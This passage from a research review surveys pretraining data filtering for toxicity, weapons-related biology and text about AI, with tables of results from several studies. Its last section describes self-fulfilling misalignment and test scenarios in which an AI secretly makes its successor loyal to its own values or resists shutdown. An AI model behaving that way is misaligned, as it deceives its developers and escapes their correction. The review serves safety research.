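Measuring how well a model predicts a group's writing avoids this problem. Longpre and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2021) and Welbl and colleagues (2021) as warnings that methods for making models less toxic, including data filters, can make models worse at handling text from underrepresented communities. That is closer to OpenAI's finding about women, but it doesn't establish how much of the damage comes from filter errors, because every community produces some toxic text, which even a perfect filter would remove.

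### Why quality filters increased toxic output

The quality filters made the models more toxic at every threshold. One reason is that toxic documents are often well written. Longpre and colleagues found that documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than less toxic ones, and that the high-toxicity documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average. Books, for example, contain more profanity and sex than most sources but also careful prose, and the quality classifier had learned to give high scores to text like theirs.

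Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They trained models on the Pile, a corpus assembled from 22 sources, and left out one type of source at a time. When they left out books, toxic output fell by 6.2% and the models' ability to recognize toxicity fell by 1.3%.

Removing the highest-quality pages increased the model's toxic output by 9.7%, when it should have reduced it if well-written toxic text were the whole explanation. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality score can't explain the pattern. The lowest-quality pages may be toxic in a different way, or measurement noise may exaggerate the changes.

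A quality classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate at finding text that resembles books and still produce a model that swears more.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

Developers usually train a pretrained model further to behave well before releasing it, so users encounter only the toxicity that remains after this correction. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model is easier to correct if its pretraining data included some toxic text.

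Their explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activity. A model has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

E_i = max_{j≠i} |v_i · v_j|,

where v_i is the direction for concept i, scaled to length 1. The measure is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. If a model has seen little toxic text, its direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with directions for unrelated concepts. Pushing the model away from toxicity then disturbs those concepts as well.

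The first test used a tiny model with four dimensions that had to learn 12 patterns. The rarer a pattern was in training, the more its direction overlapped with those of the other patterns.

They then trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum known for abuse. The posts made up 0 to 25% of the text. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal activity were only about one percentage point better on average at detecting toxic statements with 25% 4chan than with none. But more parts of the model became very good detectors, and one correction method uses those parts.

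That method, called steering, shifts the activity of the 30 best detectors away from toxicity while the model writes. Li and colleagues compared it with a polite instruction in the prompt and with two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers, and DPO trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and models trained with 10%. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and prediction error measures damage to general ability.

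| Correction | ToxiGen, 0% / 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, 0% / 10% | Prediction error, 0% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
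| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was more toxic before correction and less toxic after every kind of correction. The steering results look better than they are, because the same strength of steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more. It is fairer to compare its medium steering with the other model's strong steering, which gives similar prediction errors (2.85 and 2.88). The 4chan model was then still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The DPO results are stronger evidence, since toxicity fell on both tests with almost no difference in prediction error.

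With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and then shrank. Li and colleagues say developers should find the best share for themselves, and there are good reasons not to copy the 10% figure. The models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, while large models train on trillions, which include plenty of toxic text even when it makes up a tiny share. Mendu and colleagues labelled 2.1% of C4's pages as toxic, so the experiment compares a little toxic text with a lot. 4chan posts are also a narrow kind of toxic text.

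If the result holds for larger models, toxic pages that a filter wrongly keeps may do less harm than developers fear. The result doesn't address harmless pages that a filter wrongly removes.

### Rewriting harmful pages

*Safety Pretraining* describes a way to keep the information in harmful pages without training on the original text. The researchers scored pages for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. A small Llama model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain the context and the risks. For example, it turned the caption of a postcard of the 1920 Duluth lynchings into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. For pages that scored 4 or 5, the researchers generated conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those conversations into educational articles about ethics.

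The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of this data and then gave each one standard safety training. All of the models then refused nearly every harmful request. Differences appeared after the researchers trained them further on ordinary mathematics problems, which often weakens safety training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 38.8% |
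| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% |
| Plus articles about ethics | 20.0% |

Filtering alone therefore made the model slightly less safe by this measure, which tests whether a model tries to help with a harmful request, not whether it knows enough to help someone build a weapon. The researchers suggest that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. They added the ingredients in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show how the ethics articles would affect safety without the refusals.

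A further step reduced the figure to about 8%. The team inserted a special marker at random places in harmful text, so that the model learned to predict the marker wherever text was turning harmful. As the model writes, a search procedure called SafeBeam compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

Rewriting also changes the effect of a classifier's mistakes. The team scored each page with two classifiers and used the higher score, which makes wrongly flagged pages more common. An ordinary filter would remove a wrongly flagged page about breast cancer, while this method keeps a version with unnecessary warnings. Less is lost this way if the rewrite keeps the facts, but the printed excerpt of the Duluth conversation omits both the city and the year. The researchers don't report testing how accurately the small Llama model preserves details.

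### When to begin

Several of the same researchers later varied when these measures began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, using only safe pages until then. They trained a fourth model only on safe pages.

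With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest right after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the marker meant.

An early start also gives a model more of the rewritten text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more of this text didn't consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. They generated the answers five times, but that doesn't show how much the results would vary if they pretrained the models again.

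The models also differed on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The model trained on rewritten pages from the start scored 12.7%, and the one trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. Removing every page with any sign of harm may have removed a lot of history and news. But Sam and colleagues think the synthetic text itself helped models learn. They didn't include a model trained on the original pages, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

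### Unsafe pictures from safe training images

A filter that removed every unsafe example might still not produce a safe model. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues tested this in *No Safe Dose* (May 2026). They trained versions of a 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on about eight million images, varying the share that the safety classifier LlavaGuard had flagged as unsafe. Each model generated images for 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which were designed to elicit unsafe content.

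| Unsafe training images | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering reduced unsafe output, but most of it remained. About 1% of the pictures generated from the 1,000 harmless prompts were unsafe, whatever the training data. The share of unsafe images in the training data mattered more than their number. When Friedrich and colleagues put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of one million instead of eight million, unsafe output rose from 20.6% to 26.2%.

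LlavaGuard may have missed some unsafe images. Rebuilding the clean dataset using only images that four different classifiers all labelled safe reduced unsafe output from 16.6% to 13.6%. Labelling errors may therefore explain about three percentage points of the original 16.6%, though the smaller dataset might also have had some effect. Unsafe output rose to 23.1% with a version made from real photographs and other web images instead of the AI-generated pictures used in the main experiment.

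The measured share of unsafe images depends on the classifier. For the model trained on LlavaGuard's clean dataset, the four classifiers' estimates ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. But by all four measures, filtering reduced unsafe output.

Friedrich and colleagues think the model combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe scenes. A model that can draw a knife, a person and red liquid can probably draw a stabbing. This would explain why filtering worked best for nudity and sexual content, which a model has to see in training to draw well, and hardly affected hate or self-harm, which depend more on how the elements of a scene fit together. Replacing the model's text encoder, the part that interprets the prompt, with one trained to avoid unsafe content also reduced unsafe output, from 16.6% to 9.6%.

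The stricter filter removed many more images for its three-point gain. It discarded 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, and more than one of the other three classifiers had flagged only about one in fifteen of these discarded images. Many of the rest were probably harmless. Friedrich and colleagues found that filtering with LlavaGuard caused no measurable loss of picture quality, but they measured realism, how well a picture matches its prompt, and how much people would like it. A model that drew almost no female chief executives could still score well on all three. They released the pictures, so others could check how often women appear in them.

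Later training weakened the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues trained each model further on a small set of attractive images that all four classifiers had labeled safe. Unsafe output from the cleanest model rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same as the rate for the model with 5% unsafe images before this step. Unsafe output from the other large-dataset models rose by less, so the gap between the cleanest and the least clean shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. The researchers suggest that the extra training made the models better at generating images in general, including images that matched the adversarial prompts.

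## Filtering weapons-related science

Some developers filter pretraining data to keep a model from learning a subject rather than to change its attitudes or manners. They usually target science that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This material is hard for a classifier to separate out because the pages most similar to it are about ordinary medicine, biology and chemistry. Hazardous pages are also very rare, so even a classifier that wrongly flags only a small share of harmless pages can end up removing more harmless pages than hazardous ones.

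Dangerous science is harder to recognise from its wording than toxic text, where a classifier can at least look for insults. A paper on how an infection spreads through a hospital can help a nurse stop it, but the same text could help someone do harm. Whether a page of microbiology is dangerous depends on how much it adds to what a reader could already do. Few people can judge that, and their judgements are expensive. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of more than $200,000 for the datasets and questions of WMDP, a benchmark experts use to test knowledge that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless itself.

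Secrecy makes the errors harder to check. Only people who register can get WMDP's collection of sensitive biology papers, and O'Brien and colleagues chose not to release the pages their filters removed. These restrictions are reasonable, but outsiders therefore can't read a large sample of the removed text, whereas researchers could do so for the text removed by C4's word list.

### Anthropic's classifiers

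*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic with several kinds of classifier. The one that used the most compute gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written policy and asked it to flag documents that broke it. A small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text used less. Another method compared two models' predictions, treating a document as probably harmful if a model specialized in harmful text predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The methods that used the least compute were a fastText classifier and a list of names that call for caution, which scored a document by how densely the names appeared.

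The team had no labelled documents for testing the classifiers, so they generated some. Claude wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a version of Claude without the usual training to refuse wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. On this test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the written policy had the best F1 score, 0.96, and the small trained model came second with 0.94.

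Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so Chen and colleagues scanned the corpus with the small model and tried adding either the list of names or Sonnet as a second step. They then pretrained pairs of models from scratch on equal numbers of documents, one model on filtered text and the other on unfiltered text. Adding the list of names made no consistent difference. Adding Sonnet produced the worst filter, even though Sonnet was the best classifier on the test. Models trained on the text selected with Sonnet did slightly better on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered text.

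Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ too much from the generated test documents. A second step that can only overrule the first would also let more pages through, which could explain a weaker effect but not an increase. The result is more surprising because the harmful test documents came from WMDP, the same benchmark that measured what the models knew, so this test should have been the most likely to predict which classifier would lower WMDP scores.

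They kept the small classifier alone and chose a threshold of 0.939. The table shows how the score changed, where guessing would get 25%.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on hazardous questions | 33.7% | 30.8% |
| Points above guessing | 8.7 | 5.8 |

The filter therefore removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Each accuracy figure is given as plus or minus 0.4 points. If these are standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. At this threshold, the filter caused no significant drop on tests of prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. When Chen and colleagues filtered too aggressively, chemistry and biology scores fell most.

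This is evidence that filtering changes the model, but it provides little evidence about the classifier's errors and none about their effect on the corpus. Chen and colleagues don't report what share of the text they removed. They read some of the flagged documents and found the labels correct, which suggests good precision, but this check can't show how many hazardous documents the classifier missed.

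### A word list and a second classifier

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, gives many more details. The team filtered only for biology and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The first stage of their filter was a word list. Meta's Llama 3.3 model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the sensitive papers, and the team kept each term that had at least 40% of its uses in such papers. A term could therefore stay on the list even if it appeared more often in ordinary biology. The 6,178 terms include "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

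Any page with two or more of these terms went to the second stage, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It scored long pages in chunks and flagged the whole page if any chunk scored above the threshold. As with C4's word list, longer pages had more chances to be flagged.

The training text was 500 billion tokens of web pages from DCLM, followed by a final stage of 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and questions with answers. The team tried both filtering stages together and the word list alone, which removed every page that would otherwise have gone to the second classifier. The table shows the share of documents that some of these filters removed.

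| Filter | Web pages | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Word list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Word list, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

The word list alone removed about 34.5 million of the web corpus's 410 million pages, and the two-stage filter with the higher threshold removed about 3.9 million.

### How many removals were mistakes

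On a test set of scientific papers, some of which a model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, the word list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Together with the size of the test set, these figures imply that the list flagged about 53% of the harmless documents, most of which were about ordinary biology. It flagged only 8.42% of web pages, a rate that greatly understates how often it flags harmless writing about biology.

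Precision fell to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages that Llama had labelled. This drop is partly artificial because Llama had labelled only pages that the list had already flagged, so every harmless page among them counted as a mistake.

The same labels give a better estimate of how many harmless web pages the list removed. Llama judged about 8,500 of about 75,000 flagged pages, or 11%, to be about the unwanted subject. If those pages are typical, around 31 million of the 34.5 million web pages that the list removed were harmless. The second classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, also removed about 11% of the flagged pages. This is weak confirmation, because the classifier had learned partly from Llama's labels, and no person checked those labels on a large scale.

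O'Brien and colleagues did not score their filters on the real training text, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They read a few randomly chosen pages that the two-stage filter had removed from the final stage of training, and concluded that mistakes were probably common. The removed pages included a review of possible causes of Crohn's disease, an encyclopedia entry on combining antibiotics, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied. The filter also removed a news report about oil prices during the pandemic and a page about a college basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19.

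The basketball page shows that filtering for a rare subject can remove text unrelated to science. COVID-19 changed nearly every part of life, so a filter sensitive to words about viruses removes some text about sport, business and politics from 2020 onwards. Nobody has measured how much of this text was lost. The filter also removed translation exercises, perhaps because the second classifier was trained only on English text.

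### What the filtered models knew

The table shows the results in percent. "Both" means the word list followed by the second classifier with the low threshold. In the multiple-choice test, the model saw all four options together, and in the other test it rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Web filter | Final-stage filter | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, separate answers | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
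|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both | Both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Both | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filter reduced the models' hazardous knowledge much more than their general knowledge. When tested with separate answers, the filtered models did little better than guessing. The four filters had similar effects, although in the final stage the second classifier restored almost half of what the word list had flagged. The restored pages evidently taught the models little about the unwanted subject, so removing them added little safety.

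The higher general average in the third row doesn't show that filtering improves a model. Most of the gain came from one reading comprehension test. O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the documents removed from that model's final training stage with others that contained listed words but passed the second classifier, to keep the share of science about the same. Some of the differences may also be noise, because each row has only one model.

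Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Three other models answered 405 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions correctly from the options alone, without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues left those questions out of the multiple-choice scores in the table. On them, filtering with the word list reduced accuracy only from 73% to 49%, because removing facts doesn't remove a model's ability to guess likely answers. The team also ruled out the possibility that filtered models did badly because they had seen fewer exam questions. They trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and both improved by about two points on WMDP, so the gap between them did not narrow.

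There is less evidence on how filtering affects knowledge of harmless biology. O'Brien and colleagues divided MMLU subjects into a group that included school and college biology and a group with no biology, but left virology and medical genetics out of both because they overlap with WMDP. Medical students study these two subjects for good reasons, and a biology filter is most likely to damage a model's knowledge of them. The finding that filtering did no harm applies to abilities outside biology.

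Filtering did hold up much better than the safeguards the team added after training when they deliberately tried to restore the missing knowledge, though filtered models could still use information that appeared in a prompt. (*DETER* combines filtering with active suppression of the subject during pretraining, which strengthens this resistance further.)

### Filtering words instead of pages

A filter that removes whole pages also discards their harmless parts. If a long history of a port city has two paragraphs on a cholera outbreak, the developer must either keep those paragraphs or lose the entire history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested an alternative that removes only the tokens about the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous science and tried to preserve biology, a neighboring subject. They trained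 models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu.

Labeling tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Another model described each feature in words, and about 600 of the descriptions concerned medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. Neighboring tokens also counted if they activated at least one, so the whole phrase "insert the catheter" was labeled medical. Rathi and Radford then used these labels to train a small classifier that takes into account the text on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program.

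They tried two ways of filtering medical tokens. The gentler one leaves the tokens in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. The stricter one also replaces the tokens with a placeholder.

To compare filtering individual tokens with filtering whole pages, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters at a range of filtering thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical knowledge, models trained with token filtering were better at predicting biology papers. The page classifier was more accurate than the token classifier, with an F1 score of 0.94 against 0.89, but page filtering worked less well because even correctly removing a page also removes its harmless sentences.

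Token filtering and page filtering both became more effective in larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with the stricter token filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For page filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities, although token filtering slightly lowered their scores in biology, which is closely related to medicine.

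Filtering also affected how well the models learned to decline medical questions. After the same further training, the model trained with the stricter token filter declined medical questions twice as often as the model trained on unfiltered data, and it did not decline other questions notably more often. The model trained on filtered pages declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

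### How much error a filter can tolerate

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of labelling errors by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random, so that medical tokens became harmless and harmless ones medical. A label is correct if the classifier was right and nobody flipped it, or if the classifier was wrong and a flip corrected it. With classifier accuracy a and a flip rate r, the error rate is

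1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The classifier matched the sparse autoencoder's labels 89% of the time, so its error rate was 11% before any labels were flipped. Flipping one label in twenty raises it to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, and each further increase had a smaller effect. This fits the earlier evidence that a model quickly learns an unwanted subject from the few documents that get past a filter.

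Random flips imitate real classifier errors imperfectly. They let through a little of every kind of medical text and remove a little of everything else, whereas a real classifier might miss almost all of one branch of medicine and wrongly remove much of one neighboring subject. The same error rate would then do more damage to fewer subjects, and an average over many subjects might not reveal it.

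Rathi and Radford advise developers with a poor classifier to accept low precision in return for high recall and to train a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. They support this with an experiment in which they moved the threshold of their best classifier. More aggressive filtering gave large models a better trade-off between medical and other knowledge, with some loss of general performance. Because the experiment used a good classifier, it doesn't test whether the advice works for a poor one.

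*Deep Ignorance* tests the same advice more directly. Its word list had high recall but, by Llama's judgement, a precision of only about 11% on web pages. Filtering with it still reduced scores on one measure of hazardous knowledge to the level of guessing, and general scores hardly changed. Together, the two studies suggest that a filter can work even if it wrongly removes many pages, as long as it wrongly keeps few. This conclusion is limited to the tests that the researchers ran, which mostly didn't cover the subjects that lose the most text.

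Coarse labels are less of a problem than wrong ones. Rathi and Radford trained token classifiers on labels for whole sentences or documents, and the resulting filters were only slightly less effective. When they trained larger classifiers on labels from weaker ones, the larger token classifier was more accurate than the weaker one that supplied its labels, but the larger page classifier was less accurate. A developer who can get only rough labels therefore has another reason to filter tokens.

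*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov and colleagues, describes a method meant to depend less on labels. The developer trains a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a designated set of parameters, which can later be erased. Unlabelled hazardous text still tends to change mainly those parameters, so a missed page does less damage. When the researchers removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, this method preserved other knowledge better than filtering did.

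*Bergson* (2026) estimates how much each token in the training text improves a model's score on hazardous questions. Removing the tokens with the highest estimates raised the model's prediction error on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for removing random tokens. This method selects text by its estimated effect on the model's hazardous knowledge, which is what a developer wants to limit. A topic label only identifies text on the same subject, and some of that text may teach the model nothing dangerous. The experiment covered a short period of further training on 130 million tokens, so it doesn't show whether the method would take too much compute to use on a whole pretraining corpus.

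### A comparison with nearly correct labels

In text, it is hard to separate the limits of filtering from the classifier's mistakes. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) come closer in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models that learn from protein sequences much as language models learn from text. The team, which includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from a collection of nearly 50 million sequences.

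The researchers could identify viral proteins without a classifier because public databases record the organism each sequence came from. They made only a few corrections by hand. They don't report an error rate, but it should be far lower than for web pages, partly because whether a protein comes from a virus is a matter of fact, unlike whether a paragraph is dangerous.

With these labels, filtering made the largest models, with three billion parameters, worse on viral proteins at all three kinds of prediction the study tested. Their results on other proteins hardly changed or improved slightly. The effect grew with model size, as in the medical experiment. On one test, increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved the filtered models only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. The 36% is uncertain (the 95% confidence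 interval runs from 13% to 60%), and the team trained each model only once.

Even so, the effect was not durable, because further training on the removed kinds of protein restored nearly all of the lost performance.

The study also tested deliberate overfiltering. The narrowest filter removed 0.11% of the sequences and the widest removed 4.8%. In models with 650 million parameters, the widest filter worsened predictions of viral proteins about 1.6 times as much as the narrowest, though it removed 42 times as many sequences. About four-fifths of what it removed were nonviral sequences that closely resembled viral proteins. Its precision as a filter for viral proteins was about 18%, not much better than the word list's 11%.

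Maiwald and colleagues found that the wide filter barely changed the average result for non-viral proteins. But it removed only about 4% of those proteins. If the removed proteins make up a similar share of the test set, the models could have become noticeably worse at predicting them without much effect on the average. The tests of language models have the same weakness, because virology is a small part of any general exam.

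Few developers of specialized biology models filter their data or take similar precautions. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found at least one safeguard in 1.4% of these models, compared with 95% of the most advanced language models.

### Who pays for each kind of error

A hazardous page that a filter wrongly keeps causes harm only if somebody uses the model to hurt people. The victims would be members of the public who had no say in how the developer trained the model, and their losses could be enormous. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. But one more page may add little if the model has seen similar material elsewhere, or if the person using it can find the page with a search engine.

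Wrongly removing a page does less harm than wrongly keeping one, but the harm is more certain. People who ask about infections, medicines or laboratory work, including nurses, students and patients, get worse answers and are unlikely to know that a filter is the reason. The harm is probably greatest for those who can't easily see a doctor or read a medical journal. The model also becomes somewhat less useful, but its developer notices only if its tests cover the affected subjects.

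A threshold implies a judgement about these costs. Suppose a wrongly kept page costs K, a wrongly removed page costs R, and a page has probability p of being hazardous. Keeping the page has an expected cost of pK and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)R, so the developer should remove it when

p > R / (K + R).

O'Brien and colleagues set the threshold in *Deep Ignorance* at 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the final-stage text, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose 0.939 by looking at the trained models' results. Neither team meant its threshold to express how much worse one kind of error is than the other. If the classifier scores were true probabilities, which they rarely are, the first threshold would imply that wrongly keeping a page is about 94 times as bad as wrongly removing one, and the second that wrongly removing a page is about 15 times as bad as wrongly keeping one.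 A developer who wanted to defend a threshold in these terms could first have experts check how many pages just above and below it are hazardous.

Some of the harm from wrong removals is avoidable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model can use information it reads in a prompt, so a company that runs its own model could connect it to a database of the removed material for trusted users. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and giving trusted users a complete one. They found that a developer could train the missing knowledge back in without retraining from scratch. Either arrangement would help a virologist at a known institute, but a student or patient without such credentials would still get the filtered answers, including any gaps caused by the classifier's mistakes.

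## Filtering text about AI

Developers filter toxic text and weapons science because of what a model might write or know. Text about AI raises a different concern, which is that a model may learn from it how to behave. Novels, news stories and research papers describe AI systems that lie to their makers, resist being switched off or seize power. A language model learns to continue text, so when a prompt tells it that it is an AI, it may act as the AIs in its training text did. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. (An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers don't want.)

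*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) credits Marks and colleagues (2026) with a related theory that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them as the assistant. If this is right, text about AI could influence which character emerges.

### Five versions of a corpus

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test of the hypothesis. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web pages from DCLM, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better text that included some multiple-choice questions. Only the text about AI differed between the models.

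The team trained one model on unfiltered text and another on text filtered with a list of 685 terms. Any one of 221 of these terms, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI", "large language models" and "transformer", was enough to remove a page. The other 464 worked in pairs. The team removed a page if it contained both a word for an intelligent being, such as "AI" or "robot", and a word such as "kills", "dangerous" or "goals". They replaced the removed text by repeating the remaining pages.

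Two more models got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote these documents in formats such as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film summaries. Each describes an AI that faces a choice and explains why the AI chose as it did. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. A fifth model got the filtered text plus the documents about well-behaved AIs.

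To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Articles, essays and podcasts were the sources for 2,671 questions. The synthetic documents retell the situations in these 2,671 questions, with about 2,800 documents per question in each set. The other 1,503 come from a textbook and have no matching documents. Each model answered every question in eight versions, using four wordings with the answers in both orders.

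The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action, in percent. The further training in the last two columns was supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. In all four columns, the prompt told the model it was an AI.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after further training | Textbook questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 41 | 39 |
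| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 26 |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| AI text removed, well-behaved AIs added | 4 | 4 | 11 | 9 |

### Removing text compared with adding it

Removing text about AI lowered the share of misaligned answers on the article questions by 14 percentage points. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered it by 36 points, although the filter removed about 46 billion tokens and the added documents came to only about 5 billion. Once those documents were in the corpus, filtering lowered the share by only 5 more points.

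Further training reduced the benefit of filtering in some conditions. The benefit was still 10 points when the prompt identified the model as an AI assistant, but only 4 points when it didn't. For models also trained on text about well-behaved AIs, filtering improved results by 2 points with that prompt and worsened them by 2 points without it. Tice and colleagues conclude that the small gain from filtering doesn't justify the effort and the risk of losing useful text.

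The comparison favors adding text over filtering, because the added documents cover the same situations as the article questions, whereas nobody designed the filter around the questions. The textbook questions are a fairer test, but Claude wrote both sets of questions in the same style and about similar dangers. The team also tried adding public-domain fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion. These stories resembled the test less, and the results were much worse than with the documents written for it.

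The results for documents about badly behaved AIs give the hypothesis mixed support. Adding these documents raised the misaligned share by 6 points on the article questions but did not raise it on the textbook questions. After further training, the model trained on them did better than the unfiltered one, much as the model trained on 4chan posts became easier to correct. But when Tice and colleagues added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the share on the article questions rose to between 67% and 74%, and was still about 47% after further training. They have no clear explanation for these differences.

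### Guessing and ignorance

Random answers would give a misaligned share of 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% could reflect confusion more than bad intentions. A model that always picked the first answer would also get 50%, because each question appears in both orders, and the unfiltered model had the strongest preference for one position. Suppose a model picks the first answer regardless of content on a fraction b of the questions, and picks the misaligned answer at a rate m on the rest. Its misaligned share is then

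b/2 + (1 − b)m.

For most wordings, the models picked the first answer between 40% and 60% of the time. A rate of 60% corresponds to b = 0.2, and a share of 45% then gives m = 44%. That is still far above the filtered model's 31%, so a preference for the first answer probably doesn't explain the gap.

A more serious alternative explanation is that the filtered model chose aligned answers out of ignorance. Those answers mostly describe ordinary decent conduct, such as reporting a security flaw, so a model that has never read why an AI might hide the flaw could choose them without being any more trustworthy. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model probably knows little about such considerations. On a personality test, its answers were closer to random than the unfiltered model's, and it scored higher on traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers suggest that it had a poor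 idea of how an AI should behave.

### How accurate was the word list?

Tice and colleagues labelled 529 pages by hand, of which 230 showed AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training text. It flagged 9.3% of the web text and 7.9% of the text for the second stage. They accepted low precision to get high recall, but they don't report precision, or recall on pages they hadn't used to design the list.

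The list's precision was probably very low. It flagged more text than the entire Science & Technology topic contains, which by Wettig and colleagues' figures would be about 8% of web text after DCLM's quality filter. Some pages about AI fall under other topics, but if pages about AI made up 2% of the corpus, at most about a fifth of the flagged text would be about AI.

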